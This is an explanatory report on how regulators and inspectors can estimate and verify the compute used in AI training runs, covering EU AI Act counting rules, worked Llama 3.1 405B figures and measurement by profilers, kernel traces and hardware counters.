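# Estimating the compute used by an AI training run for verification: event counts, declared plans, hardware limits and physical measurements

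## What is being estimated, and why does anyone need to check it?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Several laws and draft treaties impose duties or prohibitions that depend on that amount, so a regulator, an inspector or a rival government may need to know it for a particular model. The developer can usually calculate it from its own files, but everyone else has to estimate it from records on the chips, the developer's description of its work, the size of the data centre or the electricity it drew.

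A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training sets those values. The developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the model in batches. In the forward pass, the model computes probabilities for the next token at each point in the text, and a score called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the token that actually followed. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the model's layers to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller. It then adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which completes one training step. A training run repeats this step many times on thousands of chips that share the work and exchange results. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that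 Meta released in July 2024, took on the order of a million steps.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. A run's compute is a total number of FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, put the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of the model's training.

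### Why rules count operations

The case for regulating by compute rests on the finding that models trained with more compute predict text better, improving along smooth curves known as scaling laws. For example, Meta's Llama Team trained a set of small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each and fitted a curve to the results. The team used this curve, together with data from Meta's older models, to forecast how the 405B model would score on a reasoning benchmark. The forecast extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and was only slightly too low.

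*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds three practical advantages. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, because it has to set aside the chips. The authors think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross a threshold. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly burdens organisations that can afford it. And outsiders can in principle check the compute from hardware use without seeing the model or its code, which a rule based on a model's abilities would not allow.

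Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Algorithms improve, so a given number of operations produces more capability each year. Developers also do more of the important work after pre-training. According to one estimate they cite, the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to this later stage. Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best measure available before a model is in use, but they would use it only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

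The European Union has the most consequential threshold in force. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider above the threshold may try to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.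 An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other duties but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

The figure itself may change, since the Commission can amend it by delegated act, without new legislation. France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure by the summer of 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

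In the United States, California and New York have both enacted laws on frontier models that use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Thresholds in proposed international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates eight such proposals on AI, none of which is in force. Four would forbid training above a set total, which is 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Three of those four would also begin monitoring or licensing at a lower threshold of 10^22 or 10^25. The remaining four proposals deal mainly with verification techniques and set no threshold.

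Llama 3.1 405B shows how accurate an estimate must be to determine which limits a model exceeds. Its training used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26. Two of the four treaty proposals would have prohibited it, while under the other two it would have used less than 4% of the permitted maximum. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of two in either direction would still put the model on the correct side of every limit, but one that was wrong by a factor of four could put it below the EU threshold or above the American one.

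### Two ways to count the same run

To judge whether an estimate is wrong, we need to know which operations it covers. Model operations are those the training algorithm requires, each counted once. Hardware operations are all those the chips execute, including repeats. The two totals can differ substantially even when the developer is honest, usually because of a shortage of memory.

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs again. Storing them all takes up a lot of the chips' memory. Developers can save memory with activation recomputation, also called activation checkpointing. The software stores only some of the activations and does extra arithmetic to recompute the rest, running the relevant parts of the forward pass again when the backward pass reaches them.

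The size of the effect follows from a rule of thumb. For each token, the forward pass of an ordinary language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about 4. The algorithm therefore requires 6. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they execute 8, and

hardware operations ÷ model operations = 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33

If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to recompute activations, they may execute about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP in a run that the developer correctly declares at 10^25. Repeating only part of the forward pass adds fewer operations. The Llama Team saved enough memory by other means to pre-train on sequences of 8,000 tokens without recomputing activations, so this difference does not arise for most of that run.

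Breakdowns also cause repetition. Large runs save the model's state at intervals, and after a failure the chips go back to the last saved state and redo the steps since then. The Llama Team attributed 148 interruptions to faulty processors alone. Saving more often reduces the number of repeated steps, but any that remain add to the hardware operations and leave the model operations unchanged.

Near a legal threshold, the choice of count can decide which side a run falls on. For example, a run with 0.8 × 10^25 model operations and full recomputation executes about 1.07 × 10^25 operations on its chips, so it is below the EU's 10^25 threshold on the first count and above it on the second. Which count applies depends on the rules about what work belongs to a run. If a count taken from the chips is a third higher than the developer's declared figure, the gap is not evidence of cheating until the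 verifier has ruled out recomputation.

### The speed of a chip and the use made of it

Estimates that start from hardware use a chip's peak rate, which is the largest number of operations per second it can perform in a given number format. The format is the way the chip encodes a number in bits. BF16 uses 16 bits for each number and FP8 uses eight. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed. Nvidia's H100, the chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, is about twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so a verifier needs to know the format to use a peak rate.

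Chips in a real training run fall well short of the peak, because they wait for data, for one another and for memory. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, expresses the shortfall:

MFU = model operations per second on each chip ÷ peak rate of the chip

In the main configuration for Llama 3.1 405B, each H100 performed about 400 trillion model operations per second, and the Llama Team reports an MFU of 41%. These figures imply a peak BF16 rate of just under 10^15 FLOP/s. MFU can understate how busy a chip is because it doesn't count repeated work. For example, a chip that executes operations at 53% of its peak rate but uses a quarter of them for recomputation has an MFU of about 40%.

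The last unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip occupied for one hour. It doesn't measure how many operations the chip performed. At its full BF16 rate, an H100 could perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. In practice it performs fewer, and a chip that is reserved but idle performs almost none.

### A run with published inputs

Developers have moved well beyond Llama 3.1 405B since its release in 2024, but it remains the most convenient worked example because Meta published the inputs that an estimate needs, which most frontier developers now withhold. Erben and colleagues found that only DeepSeek, among the companies that had released models specialised in reasoning by the time of their study, had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. Most of the Llama figures come from the Llama Team's paper. The chip-hours come from Meta's model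 card, which is titled *Llama 3.1 8B* but covers all three sizes of the model.

| Input | Public figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | Llama Team |
| Training tokens | about 15.6 trillion | Llama Team |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | Llama Team |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | Meta |
| MFU, in BF16 | 38–43% | Llama Team |
| Declared compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Llama Team |

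If all 16,384 chips had run from start to finish, 30.84 million chip-hours would amount to about 78 days. The rows may not cover exactly the same work, because the declared compute is for pre-training, while Meta describes the chip-hours as the total time required to train the model.

### Who checks whom

The operator runs the chips, and the verifier checks the operator's use of compute. The verifier might be a regulator such as the European Commission's AI Office or, under a treaty, another government or an international inspectorate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as anything that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. They have the United States and China in mind, and they assume that a state that sees a strategic advantage in breaking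 an agreement will put serious resources into hiding the breach. A company facing a European fine also has a motive to hide violations, but it usually has far fewer resources.

An operator can also report a wrong figure in good faith. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. Two careful engineers may therefore reach different totals for the same run. One may count hardware operations while the other counts model operations, or one may leave out an experiment that the other includes. These errors can make the total too high or too low, and the operator has good reason to help find them.

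An operator who deliberately under-reports compute can alter the supporting evidence to match. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute calculated in two ways, once from the hardware and once from the model's parameters, and that regulators treat a large divergence as a possible sign of non-compliance. This test works well for honest mistakes but is weak against fraud, because the operator supplies the figures for both calculations. An operator could bring Llama 3.1 405B under the EU threshold by claiming 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and 7.9 million chip-hours instead of 30.84 million, and the two calculations would agree as closely as they do with the true figures. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. That might expose the lie, but a real improvement in algorithms would produce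 the same pattern. To catch a dishonest operator, the verifier therefore needs at least some evidence that the operator could not have altered.

The verifier must also know which chips to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most facilities with at least roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller facilities are much harder to detect. At an MFU of 40%, a facility with 10,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. Finding hidden chips is a separate problem, because even an accurate estimate of what the known chips have done does not show whether others exist.

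A verifier can estimate the compute used by chips within its reach in four ways. It can capture records of the calculations the chips execute and add up the operations. It can calculate how many operations the operator's declared plan would require, given the stated model, data, training steps and hardware. It can multiply the number of chips by their peak rate and the elapsed time, which gives an upper limit on the run's compute. Or it can measure electrical power and other physical signals from outside the chips and infer how much computation would account for them.

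## Which computation belongs to a training run?

All four methods estimate a number of operations, but someone must first decide which operations to count. Besides training the final model, a developer tries ideas on small models, uses other models to generate training text, tests the results and discards some of the work.

Suppose a developer uses 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in all. Training the final model takes 7 × 10^24. An older model uses 4 × 10^24 to generate training text that the developer keeps private, and experiments and tests take the remaining 3 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's guidance, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Under the criteria that Erben and colleagues proposed in their study for the Joint Research Centre, it is 0.7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A perfect record of the chips would show 1.4 × 10^25, so the three totals differ even without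 measurement error.

### What the European Commission counts

The official guidance is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They build on recital 111 in the Act's preamble, under which cumulative compute covers the activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

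The Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Providers may leave out purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. They may also leave out the recomputation of activations, so a run with 0.8 × 10^25 model operations stays below the EU threshold even if its chips recompute every activation. Every remaining operation counts equally whatever its number format, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching from BF16 to FP8.

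The annex has no explicit rule for training steps that are lost in a breakdown and have to be redone. The lost steps did not contribute to the final parameters, so the general rule arguably excludes them. A provider that estimates compute from chip-hours could easily include them without noticing.

The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The 10^25 FLOP threshold uses the cumulative total, including compute used to generate synthetic data, so one model can have two correct totals under the same Commission document.

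The run also has no fixed end. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the start of the large pre-training run, and it treats all later development by the same provider as work on the same model, even after release. A provider whose estimate falls below 10^25 should keep monitoring its compute throughout that lifecycle, in case later training raises the total above the threshold.

Providers may use any estimation method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they should document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for estimates that providers must make before training is complete. If the reported total is between about 0.77 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. A verifier who finds a 20% discrepancy has not shown that the provider broke this rule. But the margin applies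 only to the accuracy of the estimate, so providers may not use it to omit a whole category of work.

The Commission expects its list of exclusions to change as technology develops, but it is unclear whether the list has already changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from a law firm, gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026 as dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models. Yet it describes the 2025 criterion and mentions no new rule on what to count. The firm may have the year wrong, since the European Commission's own publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025.

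### The narrower boundary in the JRC study

Erben and colleagues wanted a definition that would still apply as training methods change, so they recommend including work by default and requiring a reason for each exclusion. Their test for ambiguous techniques is narrower than this suggests. They count the computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state, and otherwise exclude it, however much it improved the model.

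The test is based on the idea that some products of computation are reusable. A collection of synthetic questions and answers can train any number of models, as a collection of books can, so Erben and colleagues do not count the compute used to generate it toward any one of them. They add that, in practice, an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. They treat discarded experiments similarly, as contributions to general knowledge about how to train models.

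Both reasons are somewhat persuasive, but the argument about synthetic data conflicts with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues accept that such work should therefore count under the Act. Their criterion is better read as a proposal for what a compute threshold should measure than as an account of what EU law requires.

To limit paperwork, the study would also let a provider leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of total training compute. The provider would certify that they fell below this level, and the regulator could still ask for any of them to be counted. The 20% comes from comparing 23 pairs of estimates, each with one figure calculated from the hardware and one from the model. The two figures in a pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean (the square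 root of the product) of two figures that far apart is within a factor of about 1.18 of each, which the authors rounded up to 1.2.

If the untracked work is just under a fifth of the total, the true total is almost 1.25 times the tracked amount. A provider that tracked 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP could have used nearly 1.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because compute thresholds distinguish between orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for identifying the largest models, but less so for deciding whether a particular company has broken a rule.

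The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies that works on safety standards, published a brief on measuring training compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues say they generally agree with the Forum's technical guidelines on measurement but differ on implementation, such as fixed reporting timelines. This suggests that developers and outside experts broadly agree on how to measure training compute, though this agreement does not settle every case below.

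### The hard cases

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Included, even for discarded samples | Excluded if other models could train on the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Excluded if other models could train on the data |
| Answers a model generates for its own reinforcement learning | Included under the general rule | Included |
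| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other |
| Running a teacher or reward model during training | No specific rule, but probably included under the general rule | Included if the output is specific to the model in training |
| Exploratory experiments | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded |
| Merging separately trained models | Training of the combined parameters included | Shared training counted once, separate training added |
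| Building a larger model from existing ones | Training of the existing parameters included | Only the component with the most compute counted |

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. But under the annex's wording, the hypothetical developer could lower its total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP by publishing the text its older model wrote, even though its chips would have done the same work.

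Discarded samples can account for most of a training run's compute. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count because the developer needed them to find those ten. Generating text requires only forward passes, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, against 6 in training. If the samples are equally long, the generating model is the same size as the trained one, and the developer trains on each chosen sample once, then generation takes 2 × 100 = 200 units and training takes 6 × 10 = 60. The total of 260 units is more than four times the compute used for the parameter updates alone.

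Reinforcement learning has the same structure. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so generating the training material took about 540 times as much compute as learning from it. Erben and colleagues count the search because the moves were tailored to what the system could do at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

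A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, a student model, often a smaller one, learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Neither the Commission nor the JRC study normally counts the teacher's own training toward the new model's compute. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stay below the EU threshold even if it owes much of its ability to a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could divide the teacher's compute fairly, because even with full access to the records there is no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into a share of the teacher's operations.

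Whether a failed run counts depends on what the developer kept. If the developer restarts a failed pre-training run with fresh parameters, only the lessons from the first attempt carry over, and the Commission's exclusion for lessons learnt by people appears to cover that attempt. If the developer instead resumes from a state saved before the problem, the steps up to that state helped form the final parameters and belong in the total. The verifier has to know which saved state the final model descends from, because the chips could be busy for the same number of hours in both cases.

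Counting rules differ most when a developer combines models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the component networks process each token. They recommend counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They argue that combining models tends to pool the abilities they already have, so adding up their compute would overstate what the combined model can do. The Commission includes the training behind pre-existing parameters, which gives 10^26 FLOP if the ten were trained separately. Erben and colleagues recognise that a developer could exploit their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. They saw no evidence of anyone doing so and would reconsider the rule if it happened.

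### How much work comes after pre-training?

We could ignore many of these distinctions if everything after pre-training used very little compute. The preference-tuning example in the JRC study by Erben and colleagues supports that view. Preference tuning teaches a model to favour answers that a judge rates more highly. The example is Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama 3.1 405B using direct preference optimisation.

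AllenAI first collected answers to a set of prompts, some from other models and some from its own. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, then calculated the probability of each answer. During training, the model calculated its own probabilities for the same answers, and the software used the differences between these and the reference model's probabilities to adjust the parameters.

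The study excludes the prompts, answers and grades because other developers could reuse them. It includes the training itself, at 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the reference model's forward pass, at 2. With about 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the calculation is

8 × (150 × 10^6) × (405 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

Pre-training had used about 4 × 10^25 operations, roughly 80,000 times as many as the tuning. The tuning raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. So little compute would not affect any threshold decision, but the authors warn that techniques like this one, which use little compute, can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for safety.

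Other stages after pre-training can use much more compute. Erben and colleagues offer an "educated guess" of 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers. That is about 1% of the model's pre-training compute and 700 times the preference-tuning figure. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and gave reinforcement learning the 20% share estimated for R1, reinforcement learning would add another 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU threshold and is 20,000 times the compute used to tune Tülu.

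The Tülu calculation is therefore a fair illustration of one technique that uses little compute, but a poor guide to reasoning models. It is harder to say how poor, because the R1 figure is one outside estimate for a model released in January 2025, and the authors caution that it may not be representative. The R1 figure does expose a weakness in their 20% rule: a developer that used 19% of its compute for reinforcement learning could certify the whole stage as too minor to track, and the regulator would have to know enough to ask about it.

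### Training on top of another developer's model

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else released. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because processing a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model.

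For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company modifying a model does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A developer that withholds this information can therefore lower the limit for everyone who builds on its model. If Meta had withheld the inputs needed to estimate the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, a company modifying it could have faced a limit about a quarter as high.

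Under the rule, the total also depends on who does the training. Suppose a model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and further training takes 0.2 × 10^25. If the original developer does the further training, its total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does it on its own behalf, that company uses only 22% of the original compute, so under the indicative test it does not become a provider, and the original developer adds nothing to its total. Records from the chips could be identical in both cases, so the verifier also needs contracts or other evidence of who controlled the training.

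### Which methods can tell the difference?

Hardware-based estimates capture all the work on the chips they cover, but Erben and colleagues point out that these estimates cannot show what particular operations were used for. They can also miss work that belongs in the total. If a developer pays another company to generate private synthetic data, the Commission's rule counts the operations used to generate it, but those operations run on chips that the developer does not control and may know little about.

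An upper limit calculated from the number of chips and the elapsed time covers everything the chips could have done, so it cannot separate work that belongs to the training run from other work. Power and other physical signals may help distinguish types of activity, but the verifier cannot tell from them whether a training step served the final model or an abandoned experiment. A calculation from the declared plan can separate the work because it treats each stage individually, but it relies on the operator to describe every stage and its purpose truthfully. Counts of execution events can separate the work only if the records also link each operation to a job and the verifier can establish what that job was for.

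## How can the operations that chips executed be counted?

A training program reaches the chip in stages. The developer's code calls a software framework, such as PyTorch, to perform operations on tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The framework selects a kernel for each operation, which is a small program whose instructions the chip's circuits carry out. A verifier can count tensor operations with software profilers, kernels with traces and circuit activity with hardware counters. Counts taken closer to the circuits tend to miss less work, but they give less information about what the work was for.

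### Tensor operations

The arithmetic in a matrix multiplication depends only on the sizes of the matrices. If one matrix has M rows and K columns and the other has K rows and N columns, the result has M × N entries. Each entry takes K multiplications and about K additions, so

operations = 2 × M × N × K

A software profiler intercepts each operation as the framework runs it, reads the sizes of the tensors and applies the formula for that type of operation. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 arithmetic operations.

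Suppose a run uses 10,000 H100s, and the records show that each chip launched this multiplication 900 million times. (A real run mixes many sizes, which the profiler would add up separately.) The total is

(1.1 × 10^12) × (9 × 10^8) × 10^4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This work takes about four weeks at 400 trillion operations per second per chip, the rate Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B. The total is 1% below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, so a small counting error could misclassify the run.

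Some errors are much larger. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some profilers count the pair as one operation, although chip specifications usually count it as two. Such a profiler would halve the total to about 5 × 10^24.

Epoch AI also found that profilers can greatly overcount or undercount operations, partly because they ignore those for which nobody has written a formula. Fused kernels make such omissions more likely. Developers often combine several operations into one kernel to avoid moving intermediate results to memory and back. If the profiler has no formula for the combination, it may add nothing to the count, even when the kernel contains a large matrix multiplication.

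Profiling also slows a job down, so developers normally profile a few training steps instead of the whole run. A verifier can multiply the count for one step by the number of steps, but then needs evidence that the number of steps is correct and that the profiled steps were typical.

### Kernel traces

A kernel trace lists the kernels that ran on a chip and when each one started and finished. It includes fused kernels, even those for which no one has a formula. A kernel's name and duration are not enough to work out how many operations it performed, so the trace must also record the sizes of the matrices it operated on.

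*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the computing systems that run language models, counts operations differently for two kinds of trace. For PyTorch traces from GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes), its tool calculates the operations per token from a description of the model that accompanies the trace, so the count still depends on a declaration. Traces from Google's TPU chips record an operation count with each event, and the tool adds these up. The TPU counts already cover every chip in the run, so a verifier who multiplied them by the number of chips would overstate the total by that factor.

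Even when the sizes are known, the chip performs more than 2MNK operations. A kernel computes the result in rectangular tiles of a fixed size. If the tiles do not fit the matrix exactly, the kernel fills the remaining space with zeros and computes those tiles in full. Suppose each tile covers 256 rows and 160 columns. The 8,192 rows take exactly 32 tiles, but the 8,192 columns take 51.2, so the kernel uses 52 and computes 8,320 columns. This adds 1.6% to the operations, which would raise the example total from 9.9 × 10^24 to just over 10^25.

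*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measured this padding on Nvidia's H100 and newer GB200 chips. For square matrices with at least 4,096 rows, padding added 2–3% on average when the size was a multiple of 128, and about 5% when it was not. The largest overhead was about 12%. Padding can exceed 50% for matrices with fewer than 512 rows, but large training runs rarely use them. One family of kernels has the tile sizes in its names, so the researchers could predict the executed operations to within 1,000 in every test. Other kernels' names did not contain enough information for this.

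### Hardware counters

A performance counter is a circuit that counts how many times some event happens on the chip. Some counters count the operations performed in a particular number format. Engineers usually read these with a profiling tool while examining individual kernels. For continuous monitoring, data centres use counters that record for how many clock cycles a part of the chip was busy. Nvidia's monitoring software reads such counters once a second by default, and at most ten times a second.

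Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, estimate utilisation from two readings. One is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the chip's dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, are active. The other is the clock frequency. To turn these into a number of operations, we also need to know how much the chip can do per cycle. An H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per cycle in a 16-bit format, so

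FLOP/s = active share × clock frequency × 132 × 4,096

If the tensor cores are active in 55% of cycles and the clock averages 1,352 MHz, the chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Adding this up over every second and every chip gives the total for the run.

The active share does not depend on the number format. Pedersen and colleagues present this as an advantage because they want to measure how efficiently the chips are working in any format. It is a drawback for counting operations, because the same two readings would correspond to 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s in FP8, so the verifier has to learn the format from another source. Pedersen and colleagues faced this problem on a run that mixed three formats, where they had to know how many operations the run had performed in each format to compare the counters with the software's figures.

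Sampling is a minor source of error. The active share is an average over the whole interval between readings, but the clock frequency is read at a single moment, and in one test it moved between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. Pedersen and colleagues measured the resulting error by reading the clock at different intervals during steady work. With one reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the error stayed below 0.22 percentage points on a utilisation of about 55%. It would be smaller over a run of several weeks.

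These counters cover only the tensor cores. Matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a standard language-model layer, so the count for an honest run is nearly complete. A dishonest operator could avoid the count by moving matrix multiplications to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, but the run would be much slower. In each processing unit of an H100, the ordinary arithmetic units perform 256 32-bit operations per cycle, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate.

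Sparsity makes it less clear what the count should be. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which roughly halves the time a matrix multiplication takes. The 2MNK formula includes the skipped operations, whereas a calculation from active cycles gives about half as many. A similar problem arises with attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. When training text consists of many documents joined together, the software can restrict attention to tokens in the same document, and a formula based on the full length then counts operations that never ran. The effect can be small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training run in which core attention operations, restricted in this way, made up about 2% of the total, and the developer left them out of its count.

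Counters can also combine figures from different jobs. An operator can divide one chip into several isolated parts and give each to a different user. According to zymtrace, which sells profiling software, most profiling tools still report a single set of figures for the whole chip. The forum post *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices* describes an impossible reading on a chip divided this way. Sharing matters if the rule applies to one model, but not much if the verifier wants the total for a data centre.

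### How closely do the counts agree?

The best evidence comes from two sets of measurements by Pedersen and colleagues. In controlled tests, they ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of known sizes on H100 and GB200 chips in several number formats. The utilisation they calculated from counters differed from the true figure by an average of 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and format. After they corrected for padding, the average error was at most 1.2 points. The correction requires the matrix sizes, which a verifier may not have.

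The researchers then compared the counters with figures from the training software, Megatron-LM, for 608 real training jobs on H100s. Megatron-LM calculated the operations from the structure of each model. Average utilisation was almost identical, at 25.1% according to the software and 25.0% according to the counters, but the two figures often differed on individual jobs. The typical difference was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilisation. The correlation was 0.53, rising to the 0.78 reported in the paper's abstract after the researchers removed 82 jobs affected by faulty formulas.

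Agreement was better for large jobs, which are the ones that matter for a compute threshold. For jobs on 768 or more chips, the average gap was between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or roughly 2–12% of the software's figure. This is well within the 30% margin the European Commission allows.

When the figures diverged widely, the authors usually traced the problem to the software:

| Job | Software's figure | Counters' figure | Problem in the software | Software's figure after correction |
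|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, 16 billion parameters | 54.3% | 25.6% | Assumed layers were larger than they were | 18.5% |
| Model with several types of layer, 8 billion parameters | 24.5% | 15.6% | Treated every layer as the same type | 17.8–18.0% in a later, similar run |
| Image and video model, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 34% | Left out recomputation | 33% |

For the mixture-of-experts job, an honest mistake made the formula give almost three times the correct number of operations. The developers had compressed the data before passing it to the experts, but the formula used the uncompressed size. The counters were more accurate, but they still read nearly 40% above the corrected figure, a larger gap than padding usually causes.

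For the image and video model, by contrast, the software's 26% was a fair measure of model operations, and the counters' 34% was a fair measure of hardware operations. Their ratio is 1.31, close to the 1.33 that full recomputation should produce. The Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, so the lower figure is the relevant one under EU law.

In this comparison, Nvidia's staff tested Nvidia's counters on jobs whose users had no reason to mislead them. The results show that the counters work on ordinary jobs, but not how they would perform against an operator who wanted to hide work.

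### Missing records

Coverage is the share of all executed work that the records include. If the records in the earlier example cover 90% of the operations, the estimated total is

(9.9 × 10^24) ÷ 0.9 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The run is now above the EU threshold instead of below it. This calculation is sound if the verifier knows that the records cover 90% of the operations. In practice, the verifier is more likely to know that they cover 90% of the chips or hours, and must then assume that the missing chips or hours were about as busy as the recorded ones. That assumption is justified if the verifier chose at random which ones to record. For example, if the verifier reads the counters of 9,000 chips drawn at random from the 10,000, the other 1,000 should on average have done similar work. The verifier has no reason to expect this if the operator chose which chips to leave out.

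A small gap in the records can make the total much less certain. The chips in the example ran at about 40% of their peak rate. If records are missing for 10% of chip-hours, the chips could have been idle during those hours or run at full speed, about 2.5 times the recorded rate. The total could be anywhere from 0.99 × 10^25 to about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, or higher if the chips switched to FP8.

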